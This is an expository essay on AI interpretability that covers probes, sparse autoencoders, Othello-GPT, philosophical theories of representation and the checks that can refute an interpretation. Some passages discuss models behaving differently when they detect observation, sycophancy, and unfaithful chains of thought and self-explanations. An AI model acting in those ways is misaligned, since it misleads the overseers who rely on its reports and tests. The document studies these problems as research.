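To build a probe, a researcher runs a network on many inputs, records the activations and labels each record with the property she is looking for. She then trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If a probe does well on new examples, the activations carry information about the property.

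Suppose she wants to know whether the cat-and-dog network represents an animal's age. Kittens and puppies in her collection have low scores for both ears and snout, so her probe learns to add the activations of neurons A and B and output "young" if the total is below 1. A kitten with ears at 0.3 and a snout at 0.2 produces activations of 0.4 and 0.3, for a total of 0.7. An adult cat with ears at 0.8 and a snout at 0.5 produces 1.1 and 0.7, for a total of 1.8. The probe classifies both correctly, and it may classify every other animal in the collection correctly.

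But the total has no effect on the network's output, which depends only on which activation is larger. If the researcher adds 0.5 to both of the kitten's activations, the probe's output changes to "adult", but the network's output is still "cat". The activations carry information about age only because age affects ears and snouts.

A probe can find only a property that someone thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder can be used without choosing properties in advance. It is a second network, trained to convert the activations into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and to rebuild the activations accurately from that list. Each place in the list is a feature, and each feature contributes a fixed pattern to the rebuilt activations.

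For example, two neurons might both have an activation of 2, and the available patterns might be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Twice the first pattern plus twice the second would rebuild the activations, but so would twice the third. The autoencoder favours the third pattern because using it takes only one feature. People, or another language model, then label a feature by examining the inputs that activate it.

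Templeton and colleagues applied this method in 2024 to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the leading language models. As Chalmers describes their results, the largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One feature responded to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, although Claude itself interpreted them.

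Chalmers warns that a feature isn't always a concept. One feature was active when the model was sycophantic, but a person can flatter others without having the concept of flattery. The feature may be a sign of the model's behavior, as a flushed face is a sign of fever but not a thought about it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature raises a different problem because other bridges can also activate it. Either its label is too narrow, or the feature sometimes misrepresents another bridge as the Golden Gate.

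### When a state represents something

Harding has proposed three conditions for a state to represent a property: it must carry information about the property, the network must use it, and it must be able to misrepresent the property. Chalmers thinks any theory of representation must allow for misrepresentation, but that this possibility doesn't determine what a state represents. The total that the age probe computes meets the first condition but fails the second, because the network doesn't use it.

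A better candidate comes from a study by Li and colleagues (2023), the main example in Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves in Othello, a two-player board game with black and white tiles on 64 squares. The lists named squares such as F5 and D6 but contained no board and no rules. Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves.

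**Information.** The researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations, with an error rate of only 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this could happen even if the model kept no record of the board. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules during its own training and work out the board from a list of moves in the activations. This is a serious possibility because the probes were non-linear, like the mappings used to find algorithms in networks with random weights.

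**Use.** The researchers then changed the activations so that the probe showed one tile as the other colour, and let the model continue. Its predictions changed to fit the altered board, and included moves that were illegal on the actual one. This is much stronger evidence than the low error rate, since altering a board that existed only in the probe's calculations would not have changed the model's predictions.

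**Misrepresentation.** After the alteration, the activations indicate a white tile where the moves have left a black one. The researchers caused this apparent mistake. The 1.7% of cases where the probe's output doesn't match the board may include mistakes the model made on its own. In each case, either the probe misread the activations or the activations misrepresented a tile. If the model's predictions also fit the incorrect board given by the probe, the mistake was probably the model's.

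A later study by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg described these states differently. Linear probes had failed to find black and white tiles, but they succeeded when trained to detect whether a tile belonged to the player about to move. A black tile is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse how it reads the states after almost every move.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, take this episode as a warning that researchers tend to project their own concepts onto a network. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, takes it as a sign of progress and compares it to the experiments biologists used to narrow down what a toad's visual system detects. The episode supports both readings, but Grzankowski's slightly more,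 because an experiment corrected the category that researchers had started with.

It did not explain everything Othello-GPT does. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite evidence that the model derives its predictions from the board partly through thousands of separate rules of thumb, whereas a person would apply a few general rules.

### What could fix a state's meaning

Philosophers who try to explain representation in physical terms disagree about which facts give a state its content. Fred Dretske started from information. On his definition, a state carries the information that there is a fire only if, given the state and normal background conditions, a fire is certain. A state that occurs without a fire therefore doesn't carry that information, which makes it hard to explain how a state could misrepresent. Dretske's solution was to make content depend on what the state indicated while the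 subject was learning. If the state occurs after the learning period when there is no fire, it still means that there is one, and so it is wrong.

Causal theories say that a state represents whatever causes it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" is needed to exclude some causes, since a painted mule can make someone think "zebra" though the thought is still about zebras. Jerry Fodor excluded the mules on the grounds that they cause the thought only because zebras do, while zebras would cause it even if mules didn't.

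Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a language model can have causal contact with zebras even if it has only processed text, because zebras cause people to write about them and this writing causes the model's activations. They also point out that a barometer can represent a coming storm even though the storm didn't cause its reading, since a drop in air pressure causes both. These arguments make it plausible that a text-only model can represent animals, but they don't show why a state that comes from text about zebras represents the animal rather than the word.

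A third group of theories explains what a state represents by its history. Grzankowski illustrates Dretske's version with a creature whose brain reliably enters a certain state near fruit. When the creature raises its arm in this state, it often gets food, so learning gradually connects the state with the movement. The state comes to represent fruit because its connection with fruit explains why it now controls the arm. The bending of a thermostat's metal strip also serves a purpose, but one chosen by an engineer rather than acquired through learning.

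Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can provide such a history, since weights that reduce errors persist much as useful traits do in evolution. They think it doesn't matter that mutations are random and changes in training are not, because both processes create a standard of success.

If they are right, neuron A can have a function even though nobody designed it to mean anything, but its history may not show which function it has. Suppose the network is given a French bulldog with ears at 0.9 and a snout at 0.1. A has an activation of 1.7, B has 0, and the network wrongly outputs "cat". If training shaped A to indicate cats, its activation is a mistake. If A's function is instead to indicate ears that are pointed in relation to the snout, the activation is correct, and training would have produced the same weights in either case. Biologists have the same difficulty with toads, whose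 visual states could have the function of indicating flies or just small, dark, moving things.

According to structural theories, a set of states represents things as a map does, by sharing their structure. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found that simple probes could recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2, a family of language models. The recovered locations closely matched real geography. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that structure alone can't settle what states represent, because different sets of things can share a structure. The exchange of Paris and Rome showed this for formal languages.

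Externalists hold that content depends partly on a system's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like ours except that a different liquid, XYZ, fills its oceans. When people there say "water", they refer to XYZ, although nothing inside their heads reveals the difference. Similarly, the bank's loan network and the cat-and-dog network have the same weights, but neuron A concerns income in the first and ears in the second.

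Chalmers suggests several ways for interpreters to deal with this, such as adding facts about the environment to their evidence or looking for "narrow" content, which depends only on internal states. For example, they can describe someone's belief as being about the clear liquid around here instead of about water, and this is true on both planets. The narrow content of an activation in A would be something like "the first score is more than half the second". This is correct for both the zoologist and the banker, but neither would learn much from it.

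No single theory of what gives an internal state its meaning covers every case. Chalmers thinks that theories based on the information a state carries work well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy. Theories based on how the system uses the state work better for those concepts, but they often leave several interpretations open. Philosophers therefore increasingly combine the two approaches, as researchers do when they intervene on a network to test whether it uses the information a probe has found.

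### From concepts to attitudes

Even a complete list of the concepts active in a model would leave out most of what an engineer wants to know. In Chalmers's example, the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, but the model could be representing either the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to kill them. Knowing which proposition a model represents isn't enough either, because the model can have different attitudes towards it. If a model represents that banks often refuse loans to members of a certain group, a regulator would want to know whether the model believes this, has it as a goal, considers it 25% likely or supposes it for the sake of argument.

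Chalmers calls the search for such attitudes propositional interpretability. He proposes to start from computational facts rather than Davidson's behavioural evidence or Lewis's physical facts. For a neural network, these include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. Lewis admitted that nobody could know all the physical facts about Karl, but engineers can know nearly all the computational facts about a network. They lack a theory of which computational facts amount to a belief or a goal.

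Chalmers suggests "thought logging" as a concrete aim, in which a second system would record an AI system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, the judgement, with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. More ambitious logs would also record the reasons for each attitude or the mechanism behind it.

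No log could be complete, because someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on without end. Chalmers would restrict the log to the most important attitudes or to active ones. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, but she isn't actively judging that it is. In a network, lasting attitudes would be in the weights and active judgements would be in the activations.

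Many people would object that a machine without a mind can't believe or want anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining "generalised propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70 degrees. The category also includes a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings, which doesn't resemble a sentence.

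This is a reasonable way to let the research proceed, since an engineer who worries about a model's goals worries mainly about what the model will do. But it also makes the attitudes easier to attribute, and attributing a goal may explain almost nothing, as with Dennett's thermostat. Interpreters of a language model therefore have to show that attributing a particular goal helps to explain what the model does, not just that it has goals in the generalised sense.

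### How close current methods come to a log

Chalmers assessed four methods in early 2025, and each of them covers only part of what a log needs.

| Method | What it could contribute to a log | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Where a network stores a particular fact | Facts nobody thought to test, and goals |
| Probes | Whether the activations encode a particular proposition | Propositions nobody specified, and goals |
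| Sparse autoencoders | An open-ended list of active features | How concepts combine into propositions, and whether the model believes them |
| Chains of thought | Whole sentences, including goals and probabilities | Assurance that the sentences match the model's internal computation |

In causal tracing, researchers give a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and disrupt the activations for the tower's name, so that the model no longer outputs "Paris". They then restore the original activations piece by piece to find which ones bring the answer back. They can also edit the model where those activations occur. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025) describes a model edited to place the tower in Berlin, which then generated the claim that people pass the Brandenburg Gate on their way to the tower.

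This looks like a changed belief, because the edit also affected statements it did not target. But Chalmers notes that such edits can fail in reverse. A model that places the tower in Rome may not mention it when asked about towers in Rome, whereas a person with that belief would normally make the connection.

Probes are also limited in practice, because a researcher can train one only if she knows whether the proposition is true in each example. This is easy in Othello, where she can work out the board position, but much harder for claims about the world.

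Feng and colleagues (2024) made some progress on how concepts combine. Suppose a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Peru. The same four names would be active in the model if the countries were swapped. Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names of people, another to find countries, and a third to determine which person the model had linked with which country. Together, the probes could distinguish the two texts, but the method works only for the kinds of statement that the probes cover.

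Chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before answering, are closest in format to a log because they consist of sentences. But Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often gave false reasons for their answers. Chains of thought also leave out much of the computation, and some models don't produce them.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe a newer method, the "activation oracle" of Karvonen and colleagues. It is a language model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. A researcher could ask it about goals without first building a probe for each one. However, its answers are the output of a language model, so they may be plausible without being faithful.

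### Probes for truth

Researchers have studied belief more than any other attitude. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann replied with *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. According to Friedman and Duede, this paper showed that a probe trained on affirmative statements failed on statements containing a negation, so the probe had not detected truth in general.

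Later work has partly explained the failure. Bürger and colleagues concluded that language models encode truth along two directions in their activations. One, the general direction, separates true statements from false ones. The other also separates them, but with the opposite sign when the statements are negated. The table uses simplified values of 1 and −1.

| Statement | General direction | Direction that reverses | Total |
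|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" (true) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Paris is in Poland" (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| "Paris is not in Poland" (true) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "Paris is not in France" (false) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows don't distinguish the two directions, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements may well learn to use the total, which gives the same value to both negated statements. A probe that learned only the reversing direction would get every negated statement wrong. Training on both kinds of statement avoids the problem.

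Marks and Tegmark (2024) had also argued that sufficiently large models represent truth linearly. Their probes worked on sets of statements not used in training, and they could make a model treat a true statement as false by changing its activations. These results make the original objection out of date, though they do not show that a model has beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for judging whether a model's internal states count as beliefs. The states should usually be true where we would expect the model to do well (accuracy), fit together logically (coherence), work the same way across different subjects (uniformity), and guide what the model outputs (use). Friedman and Duede think the newer results support accuracy and uniformity, while Goldstein and Levinstein consider it unclear whether these states generally guide what models write.

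A probe could also have found something that usually accompanies truth, such as what experts widely believe. One could test this with a popular misconception, for example that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. But if the probe marks the statement as true, the direction it found may track popular opinion, or it may track truth and the model may be wrong about the wall. Davidson's interpreter faced the same choice with the man who called emeralds blue, and she needed the rest of what he said to decide.

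### The case for starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that a state could meet all these standards without being a belief. It might instead be what the philosopher Michael Bratman called acceptance, which means treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A barrister may accept in court that her client is innocent, let this guide what she says, and keep her statements consistent with it. Acceptance depends on the practical stakes, while beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts. To find out whether the barrister also believes her client is innocent, one would have to see her in other situations, such as when she decides whether to lend the client money.

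A probe that sorts statements into true and false can't make this distinction. But a researcher could record activations while changing the stakes, and Friedman and Duede acknowledge that someone might design suitable data, though they consider this a research task in itself. Their objection therefore applies more strongly to the narrow conditions in which researchers have used probes than to looking inside networks.

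Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. Iwan Williams examined evidence that a language model selects a rhyming word well before the end of a line. He doubted that this amounts to an intention, partly because intentions usually involve commitment, and another suitable rhyme continued to influence the line after the model had selected the first. Friedman and Duede reply that sensible people also keep a second plan in mind. A traveller who has decided to take the train may still pack lightly in case she has to catch the bus. They think one can't judge what an internal state does by examining it in isolation.

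They support this with an example from a 2017 paper by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing an electric field. Researchers had studied how these fish respond to signals that affect their whole body. They realised only by watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish trying to communicate, while prey affects just a small part of the field. When they used small signals in experiments, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

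Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to study how models behave under varied instructions, requests, tools and earlier conversations. They recommend work by Geng and colleagues (2025), who tested models' stated opinions and choices before and after the models debated a question or read documents about it. For example, a model might say whether governments should ban single-use plastics and then choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. Both the stated opinions and the choices shifted significantly.

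This is useful to anyone who deploys a model in long conversations. Friedman and Duede add that one can state the result without attributing beliefs to the models. That makes the finding easier to defend, but it also means the experiment doesn't answer the question of what the models believe. Their method is most convincing to people who want to know when they can trust a model and don't mind leaving that question open.

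Behavioural evidence about goals is harder to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that language models can now carry out long programming tasks, dividing a large goal into smaller ones, testing their work and changing plans that fail. An interpreter in the tradition of Davidson and Dennett would naturally describe this in terms of beliefs and desires. But users supply the goals, each session typically starts without memories of earlier ones, and slightly rewording a request can change the behaviour considerably.

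One way to reconcile these facts is to treat each conversation as involving a separate agent with its own goals. Another is to suppose that a single hidden goal, such as pleasing the user, explains why behaviour differs between conversations. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the matter open. The second suggestion is hard to test from behaviour alone, because almost any response might please some user.

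### The case for looking inside

In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychological research and concluded from its behaviour that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski objects that psychologists can draw conclusions from a child's behaviour because they already know that children's brains resemble those of adults. Nobody has comparable background knowledge about a language model, which has also processed far more text than any person could read, so the same behaviour could come from a quite different process.

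His example of such a process is a circuit that Wang and colleagues (2022) found in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. It completes sentences like the earlier one in which Anna and Ben go to the market and Ben gives someone an apple. The circuit works roughly as follows:

1. It finds all the names: Anna, Ben, Ben.
2. It removes any name that occurs more than once, which is Ben.
3. It outputs the name that remains, Anna.

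A person would get the same answer by understanding that Ben is giving something away and that people don't usually give things to themselves. Grzankowski concludes that the circuit doesn't show an understanding of giving, although its output makes it look as if it understands. Othello-GPT impresses him more because its predictions seem to depend on its representation of the board.

Friedman and Duede could answer that more varied behaviour would also reveal the difference. For example, both names occur twice in the text "Anna and Ben went to the market. Anna bought some bread, and Ben gave an apple to", so the three steps leave no name, while a person still answers "Anna". This is a good reply, but a researcher would know to try that text after seeing the circuit and might never think of it otherwise. Investigators did expose Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, by changing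 the conditions of the test. He succeeded only when the questioner knew the answer, because he was responding to unintended cues.

Budding argues for using internal evidence without claiming that models have minds. If a network classifies cats and dogs correctly, its behaviour may fit both the rule that cats have pointed ears and the rule that cats have slitted pupils. Budding uses the term "tacit knowledge" only for a rule that describes an internal structure that causes the behaviour. Testing the network on new pictures might distinguish between the two rules, but knowing the structure also lets a researcher predict what will happen when she changes the network.

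Examining a model's internals and observing its behaviour are less separate than either side sometimes suggests. *Interaction, not Dissection* argues that researchers should treat interpretability methods as ways of manipulating a model to see how it responds, and stop trying to map contents onto its internal states. This fits the Othello experiment quite well, since altering the activations provided persuasive evidence only when the model's predicted moves changed. But the researchers could choose that alteration only because they had a hypothesis about what the activations represented. Without trying to map contents onto internal states, researchers would find it harder to decide which manipulations to try.

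According to Friedman and Duede, Cappelen and Dever go further and argue that findings about a model's mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting its mental states. They imagine a module that constrains what a brain does but isn't part of its neural circuits, so nobody could discover it by studying firing neurons. The example gives little support to their argument when applied to a trained network, because the network's weights and activations can be inspected and determine the probability of every token. It is more relevant to a chatbot, where other software may filter or change the model's output.

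Models that behave identically can still differ in ways that matter. Grzankowski imagines two models that refuse every mortgage application from Hispanic Americans. One responds to an odd, financially irrelevant property that all the Hispanic American applicants, and no others, happen to have. The other represents the applicants' ethnicity and uses it. He thinks a bank should shut down both, but that only the second implements racism. The models might behave differently on applicants from a region where the coincidence doesn't hold. If there are no such applicants, only internal evidence can distinguish the two models.

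Friedman and Duede themselves mention that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. More tests would then produce more of the behaviour that the model shows only during tests. A researcher who compared its activations during tests with those during ordinary use might find a difference that does not appear in the test results, but she would still need to see what the model does outside the tests to learn what that difference means.

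## How can an interpretation of a model be shown to be wrong?

A researcher who finds that a model's activations change during tests may misinterpret what the change means. She can't appeal to an author's intentions, as the reader of a letter might, so she needs checks that a mistaken interpretation would fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check has to be able to refute an explanation, because otherwise almost any explanation could pass. Some of the most common checks can't do this.

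### Why agreement among readers is not enough

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that the easiest check, asking people whether an interpretation seems right, measures only how plausible the interpretation is, not how faithful it is to the model. For example, developers can train a separate program to imitate human-written explanations. Readers may find its explanations excellent, although nothing in its training depends on how the model being interpreted works. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an interpretation can be convincing even if the model's prediction is wrong.

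Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, since the judge will believe she knows why the model made the prediction.

They argue against using human judgement to test an interpretation, because people who already understood the model wouldn't need the interpretation, and people who don't understand it can only compare the interpretation with how they would expect a sensible model to work. If a hundred readers agree that a network output "cat" because of the animal's pointed ears, they may agree because they all know what cats look like. They would probably say the same if the network had responded to the sofa behind the cat.

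This argument doesn't apply to some very small systems, because people understand them. Anyone can check a claim about neuron A in the cat-and-dog network against the network's weights. Researchers can therefore build a system with a known mechanism and see whether an interpretation method recovers that mechanism, though success there doesn't guarantee success on a language model.

An interpretation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others, even though the highlighted words had no influence on the answers.

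Many existing tests assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption without defending it. If it were true, a method that gave different explanations for two models with the same predictions would be unfaithful. The assumption is false for the cat-and-dog network, which gives every animal the same label as a simpler network that computes 3*e* − 4*s* in a single step, so a faithful method should explain the two networks differently.

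Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful interpretation of a complex model. An interpretation simpler than the model loses information, so it will be wrong about the model on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find one. They recommend asking how faithful an interpretation is for a particular task or range of inputs. A single failure then shows where an interpretation stops working, as it did with the formula 6*x* − 9 for the squaring network, but doesn't automatically refute the interpretation everywhere.

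### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can test an interpretation method by applying it to an untrained network as well as the trained one, much as doctors compare a new drug with a placebo. If the method gives the same results for both networks, it can't be detecting what training produced.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried this on methods that highlight the important parts of a picture. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. The most basic method they tested calculates how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. In the cat-and-dog network, where A exceeds B by 3*e* − 4*s* when both are active, it would give 3 for the ears and −4 for the snout, and different weights would give different numbers. This method passed because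 its maps changed when the weights did. Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant, produced almost the same maps even when every weight was random.

Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that these maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a neural network. When a map outlines a bird, the outline comes from the picture, so it doesn't show that the classifier used the bird.

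They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new pictures, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted parts of the image that a casual viewer would find plausible.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome of the test depends on the pictures. If a picture contains one conspicuous object, a map of outlines will look right for almost any network. The paper therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed by highlighting the relevant object. Its original failure doesn't prove that the method is useless, but it shows that a convincing map of a picture with one object is poor evidence of how the network works.

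Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and compared five conditions:

- the normal trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random ones of a similar size;
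- the same, except that the model kept the numbers it had learned for representing each token;
- a control in which the model received fresh random numbers every time a token occurred, so that no token looked the same twice.

For each condition, they trained autoencoders on activations from several layers and sampled 100 features per autoencoder. Another language model wrote a label for each feature from texts that activated it, then used the label to judge whether tokens marked in a text activated the feature. Scores for the control were near chance, as expected. In many settings, especially in larger models, scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained one.

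This happens because even random weights usually turn different words into different activations. One feature of an untrained model was active on the word "papers", and a label that mentions "papers" predicts well when such a feature will be active. Another feature, in a model with random weights, was active on "Stark" in texts about the city of Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. The labelling model described it as a feature for nouns that name people or entities with authority over something, although it only picked out a string of letters.

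Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models. Features in later layers of the trained models tended to respond to a wider variety of tokens, while most features in the random models still responded to one or a few. Some of the trained models' broader features also had accurate labels. The trained models had therefore probably learned more abstract features, which a high average score couldn't show.

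Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, the pattern that each feature contributes to the rebuilt activations stayed at its random starting value. In another, the part that determines which texts activate each feature was random. A third version let the patterns change only slightly. If the usual measures detect whether an autoencoder has found the model's real features, these versions should score much worse than a fully trained autoencoder.

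| Measure | Restricted autoencoders | Normal autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| How well they rebuild the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well labels predict a feature's activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well single features match known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| How precisely features allow edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The small differences don't prove that normal autoencoders learn nothing. Each restricted version could still train its other parts, and in the third version the patterns could turn by up to about 37 degrees from their starting direction, which leaves some room for learning. The results do show that a labelling score of 0.90 isn't enough to infer that a feature is real.

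Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. Three types recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. The researchers knew the right answer in advance, so this kind of test falls under the exception to Jacovi and Goldberg's argument.

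### The same neuron in different texts

Researchers often label a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for the language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* and found that a neuron's label depended on which texts they searched. The table describes the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer.

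| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They asked about the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They began with a date and reported an event |
| Novels | Someone took an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

A researcher who had only the Quora questions might well have announced that neuron 221 detects song titles.

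To find out how often a neuron shows different patterns in different sources of text, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four sources. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that activated a neuron most or sentences picked at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but only 14% of the random sets, so they weren't just imagining the patterns. They disagreed about whether there was a pattern in only 8% of the sets for neurons. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

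The annotators also saw the top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of all the neurons. They found patterns for 82% of these directions. If an arbitrary sum looks as meaningful as a neuron, a pattern in the neuron's top sentences is not evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent something.

Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Sentences from different sources also occupy different regions of the activation space, so each source has a different group of sentences farthest along a given direction. A simple version of this could happen with the cat-and-dog network. In a collection of only dogs, neuron A would activate most for those with pointed ears and short snouts, and someone might label it a "French bulldog detector". In a collection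 of only cats, the same neuron would seem to detect a breed of cat.

Some patterns did carry over between sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. For 5.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word showed the same trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, about twice the 3.1% expected if the two sources were unrelated. Testing a label on several sources, as they advise, takes little effort and would have refuted all three accounts of neuron 221.

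*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a related problem in vision models. Researchers usually label a visual feature by the part of the image where it is most active. But the network mixes information from the whole image, so the cause may be elsewhere. One feature seemed to respond to open mouths, but it also required eyes and a nose, as in a roaring face. Han and colleagues confirmed such causes by inserting pieces of an image and checking whether the feature became active.

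Makelov and colleagues (2023) later used the phrase "interpretability illusion" for a different problem. They claimed that researchers can get misleading results when they search for linear translations to match algorithms with networks. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions by Makelov and colleagues' definition. They also attributed the practical examples to the way the mappings had been trained and evaluated. Geiger helped develop the criticized method, so the reply isn't neutral. But its first point is fair in principle, because a test that rejects both good and bad explanations can't distinguish between them.

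### Scoring a label on new cases

A label should let someone predict which new texts will activate a feature. Researchers check this with a detection score, which *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines as a language model's accuracy at predicting from the label whether a text contains any token that activates the feature. For example, the model could try each of two candidate labels for one feature on ten texts that activate it and ten that don't.

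| | "Formal writing" | "Contract law" |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts it picks out | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Other texts it picks out by mistake | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Correct predictions | 8 + 2 = 10 of 20 | 8 + 9 = 17 of 20 |
| Proportion of its picks that activate the feature | 8 of 16, or 50% | 8 of 9, or 89% |

Both labels fit eight of the ten activating texts. But predictions based on "formal writing" are no better than chance, because that label fits the non-activating texts equally well.

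Even "contract law" looks more accurate on a balanced sample than it would in practice, because most features are active on very few texts. If one text in 1,000 activates this feature, then a collection of 100,000 texts contains 100 that do and 99,900 that don't. At the same success and error rates, the label would pick out 80 texts that activate the feature and 9,990 that don't, so fewer than 1% of its picks would be right. A label that performs well on a balanced sample may therefore describe something much broader than the feature.

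Detection scores also don't show whether a label distinguishes one feature from another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed 722 hand-labelled features from two language models. It found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". Each of those 101 could have an excellent detection score, since plural nouns may activate all of them. If the features do different things, the label doesn't capture how they differ. The paper proposes also scoring how well a label separates a feature from its neighbours.

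*DECODE* (2026) describes a failure called feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions where another feature is active instead. Suppose a feature is active on every European capital except Oslo, and one in forty texts about these capitals mentions Oslo. A random sample of ten such texts has about a 78% chance of not mentioning Oslo, in which case the label "European capitals" will seem perfect to someone who looks only at this feature. If an engineer switched the feature off to stop the model from discussing European capitals, the model would still discuss Oslo.

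Another check is to train the autoencoder again from different random starting weights and see which features reappear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that reappearing features had noticeably higher detection scores. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of well-scoring labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, so unstable features seem to concern fragments of words more often. It is reasonable to require stability, but a feature could reappear every time because it reflects a regularity in the texts that the network never uses.

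A detection score has the same limitation, because it concerns only what activates a feature. The age probe for the cat-and-dog network would have scored well, even though the network's output didn't depend on the total the probe computed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* therefore asks for predictions about what a model will do when researchers intervene on it. Someone who claims that a feature represents contract law should predict how suppressing the feature will change the model's text, and then suppress it to check the prediction.

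### What a model says about its own reasoning

Language models can also describe how they reached an answer, and researchers can check the description if they know something about the mechanism. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called circuit tracing to investigate the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. *How Anthropic's Claude Thinks*, an account of Anthropic's research in the newsletter ByteByteGo, reports that Claude adds numbers along parallel paths that involve approximation, but when asked to explain its work, it describes the method of carrying digits that children learn at school.

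A made-up example shows how the two methods could differ and still give the same answer. To add 47 and 38 by carrying, one adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, which makes 85. A network could instead estimate on one path that the total is between 81 and 89 and work out on another that it ends in 5, which leaves only 85.

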